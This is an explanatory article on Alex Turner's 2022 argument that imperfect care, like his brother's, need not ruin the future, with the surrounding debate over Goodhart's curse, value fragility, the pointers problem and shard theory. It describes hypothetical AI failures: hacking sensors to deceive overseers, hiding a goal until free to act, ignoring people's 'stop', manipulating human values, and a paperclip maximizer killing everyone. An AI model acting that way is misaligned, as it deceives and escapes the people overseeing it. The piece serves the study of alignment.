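# Alex Turner's argument that people care about each other despite imperfect motivational pointers

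## Why a slightly wrong goal was thought to be fatal, before 2022

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Before 2022, much of the field's pessimism rested on the claim that a sufficiently powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal would bring about a future that people would find almost worthless. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed this in a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. His counterexample was his brother, who cares about him imperfectly. Turner thought that if his brother became superintelligent, he would still give Turner a good future.

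The claim starts from a fairly modest result in statistics and adds some views about what human values are like. True values (V) are what the people concerned want, as opposed to any measure or description of it. A proxy (U) is the measure or goal that an agent pursues instead. A nail factory owner who wants profit (V) but rewards the manager for the number of nails made (U) faces a small version of the problem.

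### The optimizer's curse

Someone who compares many options using noisy estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one they overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The bias comes from the selection, because an option can rank first either by being good or by being overestimated by chance, and large overestimates are more likely to occur when there are more options.

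Turner's essay illustrates this with a raffle whose winner may choose one prize. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of it comes from a normal distribution around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. All the others are widgets worth 1. Widgets are harder to judge, and the estimates of them scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the book's estimate at exactly 10. A widget then has to look 9 points better than it is, or 2.25 standard deviations, and the chance of that is about 1.2%. So a single widget is no threat. With 57 of them the chance that at least one outshines the book is

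$$1 - (1 - 0.0122)^{57} \approx 0.50,$$

and with 500 it is above 99%.

With more widgets, the chooser also overestimates the chosen widget by more. The best-looking widget in a thousand looks, on average, worth about 14, and the best-looking in a million about 20, though each is still worth 1. But whoever takes a widget gives up 10 − 1 = 9, however many widgets there are. This loss is regret, a shortfall from the best available choice, and it is far from catastrophic.

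The winner goes wrong here because some prizes are much harder to judge than others. If all the estimates were equally noisy and the winner had nothing else to go on, choosing the highest would still be the best policy, even though that estimate would be too high. According to the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse is the over-optimistic forecast, not bad decisions as such. When the noise is unequal, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward what one believed beforehand and moves the noisier ones further. Suppose the raffle winner expects prizes to be worth about 5, give or take 4. The correction might then lower a widget's estimate from 12 to 8.5 but a book's only from 10 to 9.7, so the winner takes the book.

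### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, applied the effect to AI and called it Goodhart's curse. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. IBM, for instance, once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded them for writing longer programs rather than better ones. The term was in use by the end of 2017, when Scott Garrabrant divided the curse into separate mechanisms in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*.

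Yudkowsky's own account is Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website of explanatory pages. His claim is that an agent strongly optimizing a proxy U will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds the true values V. The agent needs no ill will for this. Any plan's score is the sum of its true value and the error in the score:

$$U = V + (U - V).$$

A search for the highest U favours plans that are very good or that U greatly overrates. If very good plans are scarce and very large errors are not, the search ends at a plan that U overrates. A more powerful agent searches more plans, so it has more chances to find one of these. In his view, the Bayesian correction has the same problem, because a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the prior and in the estimates of the noise.

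The raffle looks harmless partly because even its worst prize is worth something. In a harsher example from Yudkowsky, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five others would lose $20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten. How much it loses depends on how bad the available options are, and an agent with power over the whole future has some very bad ones.

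An obvious repair is to have the AI treat U as an estimate of what people want, and improve the estimate as it learns. Yudkowsky replies by distinguishing U from T, the formal target that the designers give the AI in the hope that it means V. U is then the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, the errors in that estimate disappear, but the gap between T and V stays. If the designers made a mistake in writing T, the AI will estimate the mistaken target more and more accurately.

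In his example, the designers define human values by some reference to human brains. The young AI knows little about brains, so it is unsure what T favours and treats human behaviour as evidence, including a warning that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain with molecular nanotechnology and is no longer uncertain. The optimum of T, as the designers happened to write it, turns out to be feeding people heroin, because that is what human brains maximally want. People shout "stop!", but the AI already knows everything about brains that T requires, so the shouting doesn't change its estimate. T was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had made it cautious enough to avoid the outcomes where the mistake mattered.

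Permanent doubt about T also has problems. If the AI can never get evidence about T, then human shouting gives it no evidence, and it will again ignore the shouting. If the AI is so cautious that it never underestimates the danger, it may never act. Yudkowsky expected programmers to lose patience with that and switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe. Any flaw in their idea of "safe" would then become a new loophole.

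The heroin story shows that a target can pass every early check and still fail once the AI knows more. But Yudkowsky chose a T with a disastrous optimum, and the example gives no way to estimate how many other slightly wrong targets have one.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the curse in a convincing way, though other researchers proposed some in later years. He also gave a case where the curse mostly fails to apply, which he credited to Garrabrant. Suppose X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and an agent that wants X can see only Y. Picking the option with the highest Y is still the agent's best way to get a high X. X will fall short of Y but will probably still be high. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, an option four standard deviations above average on Y is on average two above on X.

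An AI that learned to optimize smiles as a proxy for happiness would score highest by making tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. Yet a world optimized for true happiness would have more smiles than usual, though only a tiny fraction of the possible number. Yudkowsky took this asymmetry as a hint about the missing conditions. The proxy, U, has many peaks, and one of them lies where true value, V, is highest, but U's tallest peak is somewhere else, where V is low. A reader's comment on the Arbital article comes close to Turner's case. The commenter suspected that optimizing U would go less badly if U were a friend's utility function, because friends have learned similar high-level concepts and only give them different importance.

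### From regret to ruin

Goodhart's curse alone implies a shortfall of unknown size. To conclude that the future would be worthless, one must also believe that the places where U and V differ are terrible by the standard of V. Yudkowsky had asserted something like this in 2009, in *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that unless the goals that shape the future carry over human morals reliably and in detail, it will contain "almost nothing of worth". He expected a dull future, and had no objection to a strange one full of beings unlike us. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. Another mind has the feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend when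 it has done neither. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with this use of "fragile" and calls the idea a core assumption of the argument that AI is dangerous.

Yudkowsky immediately qualifies the essay's slogan by adding that not every single blow would shatter all value, but that more than one possible single blow would. In his examples, some part of human value is missing completely, rather than all of it being slightly wrong. He mostly states the thesis in the essay without defending it, because the defence, he estimates, relies on three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog Overcoming Bias.

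*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about goals that omit some of what a person cares about. It models a world with L attributes that the person cares about, and a robot whose reward depends on only J of them, with J < L. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force the robot to make trade-offs. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its reward is at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it for more of a rewarded one, so it would not have settled.

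That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their main result gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact (roughly, no attribute can go to infinity while utility stays above u). Then optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. In one of their examples, a recommender system optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality, while its designers also care about content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises for a while and then falls quickly.

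The theorem does support the pessimistic claim, but only for a robot whose reward ignores some attributes altogether. Those attributes fall because the reward ignores them, and the damage is unlimited because they can fall without limit. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that gives some weight to all L attributes but gets the weights slightly wrong.

### Mild optimization

Yudkowsky's suggested remedy was to make the AI optimize less hard. In *Mild optimization* he describes an AI that is given the task of painting one car pink, does so, and then stops. This behavior is hard to specify. If the AI's utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, extra pink cars add nothing directly. But the AI still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and turning all reachable matter into pink cars might make it slightly more certain that at least one car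 is pink. If the AI may instead accept any plan with an expected utility of 0.95 or more, it can stop early, but the extreme plans also meet that threshold, as does the plan of replacing itself with a maximizer.

He thought Jessica Taylor's quantilizer might be partial progress. It is an agent that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes instead of choosing the best one, and it is at least not indifferent to becoming a maximizer. He doubted that it was quite the right design, since good long-run outcomes may be so improbable by default that a quantilizer would not reach them. He also left open the problem of how to keep an optimizer mild when the easiest way for it to finish its job may be to build another optimizer that is not mild.

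### The pointers problem

Goodhart's curse would matter much less if designers could point an AI at exactly V. A motivational pointer is whatever in an agent's motivation directs it at a particular thing, such as another person's wishes. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the difficult part of "pointing to human values" is the pointing, which he considered the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

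Suppose an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one without it. The pictures of another world include news coverage of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may well learn that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news, and favour worlds where the killing stays out of sight. It would then be optimizing the person's estimate of how good the world is, but the person cares about how good it actually is.

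Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of the pictures doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody can foresee all the effects of those actions. We also can't learn everything people care about by watching their choices. For example, someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

Wentworth thinks these failures share a cause. Human values depend on variables in a person's world model, the internal picture of what exists and how it behaves. People infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from what they sense, and some of what they infer may not exist. Suppose an AI is trying to help a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If it adopts the person's world model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, better model, that model may not contain the thing the person values. The pointers problem is how to get an AI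 to pursue the things human values refer to, when people's own world models define those things. Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless in every case. For instance, "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien with a very different world model could recognize.

Readers interpreted the post in different ways, and in January 2021 Abram Demski wrote a clarification, also called *The Pointers Problem*. He assumes, based on Goodhart's law, that an approximate value function is almost never good enough, so the pointer has to be right. He then distinguishes five problems.

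- Amplified values: people cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to evaluate better than they do.
- The compressed pointer: designers cannot hand over human values in full, and need some small piece of information that gets the AI to learn the rest properly.
- Identifiability: many different sets of values fit the same human behaviour. Stuart Armstrong had shown that a preference for simple explanations does not fix this, and that a learner can even end up with the values reversed.
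- Ontology mismatch: the AI's model may lack the things that people value. Demski took this to be Wentworth's main subject.
- Wireheading and manipulation: an AI that serves human values while still unsure of them may have an incentive to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression instead of ghosts. People speak of depression as one thing, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. An AI might model each of those phenomena in detail and have no variable for depression, while the people it serves want depression gone. Convincing them that it is cured would be the wrong goal, and using their cruder model would waste what the AI knows. He proposes that the AI use whatever models people would themselves trust to track the things they care about, just as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist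 to judge the patient's depression better than the patient can.

Two of Demski's remarks apply to people as well as machines. First, an agent with a compressed pointer can have the goal of cooperating with someone without knowing much about what that person wants, so its goals can be aligned with theirs without being the same. Second, in discussing identifiability, he observes that people quite often work out what others want and believe. He infers that they must rely on some prior knowledge, which designers would have to find and build into an AI.

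## Turner's argument of 2022 and the replies it drew

Turner wrote the essay in early August 2022 and published an edited version on 8 November, according to LessWrong. He warned that he now found the presentation somewhat confused, but said he was publishing it because something is better than nothing. Raymond Arnold, who filed the essay in LessWrong's list of posts on *The Pointers Problem*, wasn't completely sure it belonged there. Wentworth had asked how an AI's goals can refer to things in a person's world model at all, while Turner asks how accurate such a pointer has to be for the resulting future to be good.

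The example of his brother, whom he now imagines as a superintelligent dictator, conflicts with the argument that any imperfection in an agent's values ends in catastrophe. At least one of these must be true:

- his brother cares about him "perfectly";
- his brother, as dictator, would bring about a future that is worthless by Turner's true values;
- the argument is wrong.

Turner thinks the argument is wrong, though he grants that his brother's dictatorship might be bad for other reasons. Most of the essay is a dialogue between him and an imagined Yudkowsky. He tried to give his opponent good counterarguments, but he doesn't claim that Yudkowsky would endorse them.

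### The dialogue

In the dialogue the brothers swap places, and Turner becomes the powerful one. He supposes that nobody builds artificial general intelligence, that lifespans get longer, and that he gradually becomes very old and very smart. He wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own standards, but this desire surely contains errors. If Goodhart's curse works as described, his growing intelligence should magnify those errors until his brother deeply regrets the result.

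Turner thinks this prediction is flatly wrong, and his evidence is introspection. He imagines being offered an improvement that would make him harm his brother, and finds that he would refuse. In a footnote he admits that biological humans may struggle to become more intelligent while keeping their values, but he thinks the main point still stands. This issue needs more than a footnote, because most of the dispute is about whether care survives a large gain in intelligence.

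The imagined Yudkowsky isn't surprised that humans pursue human values, such as helping relatives. Turner answers that he values his brother achieving his brother's own values. His mind therefore contains a pointer to what another agent wants, and such pointers are supposed to be very hard to build.

His opponent then argues that selection strongly favoured cooperation among kin and, over many generations, built complicated, finely tuned machinery for it. On this view, caring about a brother feels simple only because that machinery is already in place. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of people's own genes, including through relatives) but never got people to value it. He finds it hard to believe that the same process produced an error-free pointer to a brother's preferences, and one that still works in a modern environment very unlike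 the ancestral one. He thinks it more likely that the pointer has errors and that they do less damage than the curse implies.

Turner also complains that evolution explains how the mechanism got there but not why it works. Similarly, knowing that a garage would have gone out of business if it made slow cars doesn't explain why its car is so fast. The imagined Yudkowsky concedes this. He doesn't know why the mechanism works, and he expects AI to kill everyone before anyone finds out. Turner doesn't know either, but he says that they are debating a prediction, and that the prediction looks false whether or not anyone can explain why.

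He goes further and claims that he would never improve himself into someone who would foreseeably harm his brother. He accepts that the optimizer's curse is real. If he rated a trillion plans for improving himself and took the highest-rated one, it wouldn't be the best plan, and it might be worse than doing nothing. But he already knows that this is a bad way to choose, so he wouldn't choose that way. This is probably the most important move in the dialogue, because it attributes the problem to a particular decision procedure, which an agent could avoid, rather than to the errors in his values. The weak spot is the word "foreseeably", since a long series of improvements that each looked harmless at the time could still take him somewhere he would never have agreed to go in one step.

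Turner concludes that some step of the argument is invalid, wrongly framed, or inapplicable to humans, who were the only known example of general intelligence and among whom there are billions of cases of people caring about each other.

The imagined Yudkowsky explains the human case as mild optimization, meaning that humans don't search hard enough to run into the really bad forms of the curse. Turner says this leaves him as confused as before. He asks what counts as a "powerful enough search" and why we should believe that agents will ever do one in the sense that magnifies imperfections. Without a separate way to tell mild optimizers from powerful ones, one could call any agent that successfully cares about somebody a mild optimizer, and no observation could count against the theory.

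His opponent replies that human minds are a mess of heuristics, and that an AI's cognition will sharpen such a mess into something coherent. Turner answers that "humans are a mess" covers a huge range of hypotheses without identifying the one that explains what protects his brother. This is a fair complaint about the explanation, but a difference between humans and AI may be real even if nobody can explain it, and Turner had only human examples to go on. He stops the dialogue where he doesn't know what Yudkowsky would say next. By then he thinks the rule that value pointers must be perfect is much less likely to hold for real agents. He also suspects that if nobody had noticed this flaw, other arguments about alignment have flaws too.

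### Replies that the brother's care is perfect

One commenter thought it "not absurd" that Turner does care perfectly, in the sense relevant to his argument. On this view, he can make mistakes today and still care perfectly, as long as he would correct them as he became better informed and more intelligent.

In the notation of Yudkowsky's heroin example, V is what the brother really wants, T is the target that Turner's motivation fixes on, and U is Turner's current estimate of T. If T is "whatever my brother wants", then T and V are the same. Turner's U will be wrong in places, and he may buy a present his brother dislikes, but he will learn from that, and greater intelligence will help him learn faster. The heroin AI lacked this advantage because its T was wrong.

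The commenter added that "caring about the values of person X" is relatively simple, so evolution could plausibly have produced it, whereas the values themselves may be too complicated for that. If so, Turner's puzzle about how evolution got so much right mostly goes away. The reply helps Turner by making an exact pointer look much easier to get, but it keeps the rule he is attacking, since T still has to match V. It also isn't obvious that anyone's T matches V that exactly, because people who love someone usually also want that person to live nearby, to be grateful, and to agree with them about how to live.

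Another reader argued that Turner's way of caring came from thousands of years of cultural trial and error, rather than from evolution or his own reflection. Generations of people who suffered from clumsy love pushed back against it, and philosophers and scientists turned their complaints into better ways of caring. The reader considered it essential to this process that the people receiving care had the power to make those giving it listen. On this view, where people do care in a way that would survive a great increase in intelligence, some part of the system really is perfect. But such people may be rare, and Turner's billions of examples may not exist.

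The emphasis on pushing back creates a difficulty for the original example, whichever brother becomes powerful, because nobody can force a superintelligent dictator to listen. If victims' protests made modern care what it is, a dictator must have learned from them so well that he no longer needs them.

### Replies that the brother would ruin the future

The same reader expected most people to fail this test. A Stone Age or medieval person with superintelligent power would probably make their loved ones miserable by imposing some idea of what they ought to want. Someone who had known mostly hardship and pain might decide that the greatest kindness is to give everyone endless pleasure, with or without their consent. The reader guessed that even today, if you picked two people at random who sincerely love each other and made one of them a god, the other would have a fairly miserable life.

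A second reader disagreed, arguing that if Stone Age people understood the physical consequences of their actions, they would probably do many nice things for friends and family, such as giving them lots of resources. The reader thought people have become better at caring mainly because they are better fed, better educated and generally smarter, and that philosophy had little to do with it. The reader also pointed out that the ancient Greek philosophers weren't pure hedonists and valued flourishing, so the wish to force pleasure on people may be a modern invention.

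The first reader accepted much of this and moved the case to the Middle Ages, when many people held religious and nationalist ideas of the greater good that would be catastrophic on a large scale. They allowed that a careful education might lead a medieval person to share modern moral views, but saw danger in letting such a person run their own education after becoming a god. Both sides were guessing, but the exchange illustrates how an agent can care sincerely about someone and still do great harm through false beliefs about what is good for them. Turner's brother presumably has some false beliefs of this kind too. Whether he would drop them in time depends on how he would change his mind, which the essay doesn't discuss.

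Another commenter thought the main problem was generalization, since learning from examples works best when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A large gap in intelligence would break that assumption, and Turner's behaviour would then depend on how his mind handles unfamiliar situations. The commenter expected that even ten times more computing power would lead Turner to do something really bad to his brother, but gave no argument for that number. Turner's dialogue already contains a partial answer, that care for kin has survived the move from the ancestral environment to the modern one. That move changed people's circumstances greatly, but it didn't comparably change one brother's intelligence relative to the other's.

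A reader asked a related question: should Turner give his brother advice that the brother can't understand but would accept on trust? The brother's agreement would then give Turner little evidence that the advice is good.

The most probing objection was about introspection. A commenter said that when Turner looks inward, he finds that *if he noticed* a difference between what he was pursuing and what his brother wanted, he would do what his brother wanted. But Goodhart's argument applies to the whole of Turner, including whatever in him checks for such differences. That check can use only a proxy for what his brother wants, so it would fail to warn him if things were going wrong.

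Turner didn't accept this. He said he wanted to know whether, as a matter of falsifiable fact, he would bring about good outcomes for his brother. He then swapped the roles back, so that his brother has the power, V is Turner's own values, which he has access to, and U is his brother's model of them. Turner knows his brother well enough to have some idea of what that model contains, and he still predicts a good future. Turner could also ask his brother what his brother would do.

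The commenter replied that the prediction might well be true, but that introspection wasn't enough to establish it, even when extended to other people. As an example, the commenter recalled having definite beliefs at age five about what they would be like later, which turned out to be wrong. The commenter also couldn't say how well their adult self matched the child's wishes, because the child was too confused.

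Swapping the roles gives Turner better knowledge of V, but it doesn't tell him what his brother would become, which the example of the five-year-old illustrates. The example also partly supports Turner. Many children who love a brother at five still love him at forty, although they could have predicted almost nothing else about themselves, but they grew up among people who could correct them.

### Replies that blame the argument, or its reading

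One reader agreed with Turner that something was wrong with the argument and suggested what it was. In the reader's example, an agent has to choose between two roads. Neither is worth anything in itself, but one leads to ten later options and the other leads only to the one of those ten that currently has the highest estimated value. An agent that values each road by the best estimate at the end of it will rate the two equally, which must be a mistake. The estimates are noisy and will improve before the agent makes its final choice, so the road with ten options is better because it lets the agent use what it learns on the way.

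A sensible agent that is unsure about values will keep its options open. The reader thought the same applies to helping other people, and that an AI that increased people's "empowerment", their own ability to get what they want, would need to know very little about their values. In Turner's case, his brother could make up for a poor model of Turner by leaving him free to run his own life.

Another reader objected that people with more power can do themselves terrible harm. This reader pointed out that we put fences on stairs and restrict dangerous drugs, and that an AI shouldn't teach people to build a nuclear weapon in the garage. The first reader answered that a fence empowers a child, because death and injury are far more disempowering than a fence, and that the AI should judge this by its own, better world model instead of the child's. This answer works for a child who doesn't understand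 stairs, but less well for an adult who knows exactly what a drug does and wants it anyway, because then the AI has to decide whether the wish is a mistake. The objector thought that telling people's mistakes from their values accounts for most of the difficulty of alignment.

A different commenter thought Turner had read the curse too literally. It is an informal statement, and it doesn't mean that every difference between U and V, however small, leads to ruin. "Small" here means small in the space of all possible minds, where two humans are practically in the same place. If somebody could specify a utility function within 10⁻³² of humanity's, the commenter would want to build an AI with it immediately, but said that nobody can specify one whose correlation with human values is even 0.5.

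Much of this is a concession, because Turner was attacking the rule that pointers must be perfect. The commenter gives up that rule and claims instead that present methods would miss by a long way. Having similar brains can't be all that makes the brother safe, since strangers are also very close together in the space of possible minds and have done each other appalling harm. The figure of 0.5 doesn't prove much either, because optimizing a proxy with that correlation still gave good results in Garrabrant's case. The outcome depends on how the errors behave at the extremes.

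### Values as a region

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reached a similar position shortly before Turner published, and his essay refers readers to her. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published on 31 August 2022, Grace (2022) argued that human values are a region and not a single point. People would probably still disagree somewhat after as much reflection as they liked. If an AI's values fell inside the region that human values cover, its control of the future should be no worse, in expectation, than control by some other human. She allows that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose ideal future is far better than anybody else's, but such a person should worry about other people as well as AI.

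Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection happened to go, so a slightly misaligned AI might have the same values as some version of you. Society can also use incentives to keep a larger range of values in check. Most of the time, evil people don't do anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects the range that incentives can keep in check to be smaller for more capable creatures.

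To show that we are doomed, then, we would need to know more than that we can't align AI perfectly. We would need to know how close is close enough, which nobody does, and how close training will get. She calls the remaining distance from perfect alignment *d*, and more training data reduces it. But if an AI learns some quite different goal and hides it until it is free to act, *d* could be almost anything. If developers can avoid that, she finds it plausible that *d* is very small. She also couldn't think of a slight difference that would be a catastrophe, and she questions whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction a little more, relative to joy, than it should.

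Grace says Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom shows only that value doesn't survive when one of its components is set to zero. You could call human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet image generators in 2022 almost never left out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She suspects that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down from memory, and that people kept the conclusion after machine learning had changed the method.

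In October, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agreed that some small differences are harmless and gave a condition for it. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than ε in any state of the world, so that |U(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε for every s. Let s* be the state that is best by V, and ŝ the one that is best by U. Then

$$V(\hat{s}) \ge U(\hat{s}) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge V(s^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

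The middle step holds because no state has a higher U than ŝ. The agent loses at most 2ε, however hard it optimizes. The raffle has no such bound, since normally distributed errors have no upper limit.

Jenner and Treutlein expect the errors in an AI's goals to look more like the widgets. The goal would be nearly right in situations that people can easily judge, and completely wrong in some others. In their main example, an AI hacks all the sensors so people believe things are fine when they aren't. Training on human approval would reward this, because the people giving approval see only what the sensors show. Wentworth's example of mass graves that never reach the news is the same failure. Jenner and Treutlein say human disagreements seem to be of the harmless kind, because presumably everyone would dislike the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

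The best reason to doubt that the brother tells us much about AI is that nobody trained him by rewarding him whenever Turner *looked* happy to an observer. This difference supports Turner's claim about the brother himself. He presumably wants Turner to be well, and wouldn't be satisfied with reports that Turner is, so his errors may stay within some tolerable ε.

The analogy to generated faces doesn't reassure Jenner and Treutlein either. They argue that a generator produces new examples of something it has seen many times, and there are no examples of superhuman performance to copy. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for the image that a face-recognition network scores highest, but that image isn't a face. In a separate discussion of the analogy, some readers objected that image generators sample from realistic images instead of running such a search, and that a planner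 might likewise sample from realistic futures. An opponent replied that sampling keeps the results good by keeping them typical, whereas most good futures would look very strange to us now.

Another participant thought the faces were irrelevant. This participant expected a superintelligent AI to have a good model of human values, just as it would of chemistry, and worried that it wouldn't care about those values. The brother is in nearly the reverse position, since he cares about Turner despite having a patchy model of him.

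## Turner's explanation of how imperfect values can suffice, late 2022

In the dialogue, Turner couldn't say what protects his brother. He gave an answer in other 2022 essays, which grew out of work with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science. On their account, an agent's values guide its search for plans. The agent isn't looking for plans that trigger those values as strongly as possible, so it has no tendency to seek out their flaws.

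### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, starts from how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone whose brain's reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, so that similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations. The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations.

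For Turner, valuing something just means having such influences. He thinks people probably care more about friends they can see because those influences mostly formed when the friends were present. He and Pope say that when several shards are active at once, each bids for plans, meaning that it makes the person more or less likely to adopt them.

### Deleting a rule

In an essay on what he called "nonrobust" decision-influences, Turner imagines someone who values candy. This value consists of a few thousand small rules, which tens of thousands of rewards have built up over a lifetime. Three of them, with made-up numbers, are:

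- if the thing in the centre of view looks like candy, grab it;
- if hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and candy seems obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal;
- if someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

Without the salivation rule, the person would still grab candy and plan how to get it, so they would still value candy in the ordinary sense. It also wouldn't matter much if the word "sweets" triggered the rule instead.

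This is compatible with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which concerns a robot that gains by sacrificing whatever its reward omits. The candy lover gains nothing from the missing rule and so has no reason to exploit its absence.

Some changes to the rules would matter. If every rule had "flower" in place of "candy", the person would eat flowers when hungry. It also matters how many situations the rules cover and how often those situations arise. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will stay away and try to get rid of the problem. So an agent can have a bad motivation in some situations and still act well, provided it can anticipate them.

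Charles Foster, a co-author of the series, pointed out that this dependence on situations also means that an influence training produced in one situation may not be active in another where the designers want it. This seriously limits the comparison with Turner's brother, because a superintelligent dictator would spend much of his time in situations that his upbringing never included.

### Values that steer the search

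Turner calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, because a bundle of rules need not have an overall score to maximize. If someone searched for whatever triggered the candy rules most strongly, they would probably find a strange input that triggers them without containing any candy. Turner doesn't think this would show that the person never really cared about candy. The search in Yudkowsky's heroin example fits this description fairly well.

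In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope added that people's values affect which plans occur to them, as well as how they compare those plans. A person wondering how to get someone's mother out of a burning building first imagines firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that threw her body into the street would also get her out, but hardly anyone thinks of that. People therefore choose among plans that are already mostly decent.

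This makes the "mild optimization" that Turner found unhelpful in the dialogue somewhat more concrete. Humans avoid the worst of the curse partly because they never consider most of the terrible plans. It isn't clear how much this would protect an agent that is far better at thinking of unusual plans.

Turner contrasts his view with designs in which one part of the system, the grader, scores plans and another part tries to maximize that score. He imagines a mother whose son is goofing off at school, and gives her two unrealistic options. She can make her son care about working hard, or make him care about doing things she would judge to be working hard.

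The boy who cares about her judgement will look for the plan she would rate most highly, so if an attractive gym teacher makes her overrate a plan, that plan becomes more appealing to him. For him to keep choosing hard work as he gets smarter, she would have to judge every plan he could imagine well enough that the top-rated one really involved hard work. The boy who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her. Jenner and Treutlein's AI that hacks the sensors resembles the boy who wants good judgements, and Turner agrees that such an AI would be very dangerous.

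Turner anticipated the objection that he had simply assumed a well-motivated child. His claim was that one can describe an aligned agent naturally in terms of values, but not in terms of maximizing a grader's score. He said he wasn't claiming that an AI is aligned if you assume it is. His claim seems right, though it doesn't give the mother a method for producing the child she wants.

### Why an agent would avoid fooling itself

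Even an agent with good values could fool itself by searching too widely. Turner's argument that it wouldn't is about a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, whose main motivation is to produce diamonds. It has four steps:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to.
2. It can compare two ways of spending its time. It could improve its methods of making diamonds, or it could search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might trick it into thinking that a plan makes lots of diamonds.
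3. It knows that simulating those superintelligences doesn't lead to many diamonds.
4. It therefore works on its methods, and avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. A commenter on the earlier essay had objected that any error check in Turner is itself only a proxy. But the agent only has to know that a huge search for the highest score tends to turn up deceptive plans; it doesn't have to recognize each one. Vivek Hebbar, in a comment Turner liked, described an evaluator that knows it is imperfect and so gives a low rating to the plan "search widely and take whatever you rate highest". This answers the dangers of extreme search well, but it does less about ordinary mistakes that an agent could make without searching very hard and has no reason to suspect.

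Turner also expects Nate Soares, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to object that the curse would return, since getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options. Turner answers that the agent doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and will avoid this if it can predict it. He imagines Soares responding that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts that the AI has a problem of this kind, but thinks it would have advantages that human designers lack.

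Turner doesn't claim that the curse disappears. If he is choosing among three research directions and is grumpy while considering the second, he may wrongly reject it. But he doesn't expect to die from mistakes like that, because the plans he normally considers involve fairly small errors.

All this protects only the agent's own values, which other people may not share. In one exchange, somebody suggested that when an AI searches for plans its shards favour, it is, from a human point of view, searching for places where those shards differ from what humans want. Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for differences from a parent who likes latte. The answer is presumably no, but he agreed that some differences are deadly. If a superintelligence cares about paperclips and not about people, and optimizes the whole future, then everybody dies. The AI has made no mistake about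 paperclips, so this isn't the optimizer's curse. Turner's brother is safe to be around only if his values include care for Turner, and the four steps can't supply that.

Turner said he had no satisfying pseudocode for a reflective planner, but he offered a rough sketch that he said left a lot out. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts the first one whose predicted consequences its diamond shard rates above those of the current plan. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. (As printed, the sketch rates the old plan again instead of the changed one, presumably by accident.) The agent still adopts plans because they raise an internal score, and enough rounds of this amount to a search for high scores. Any protection has to come from which changes the agent thinks of and how well it foresees its own errors.

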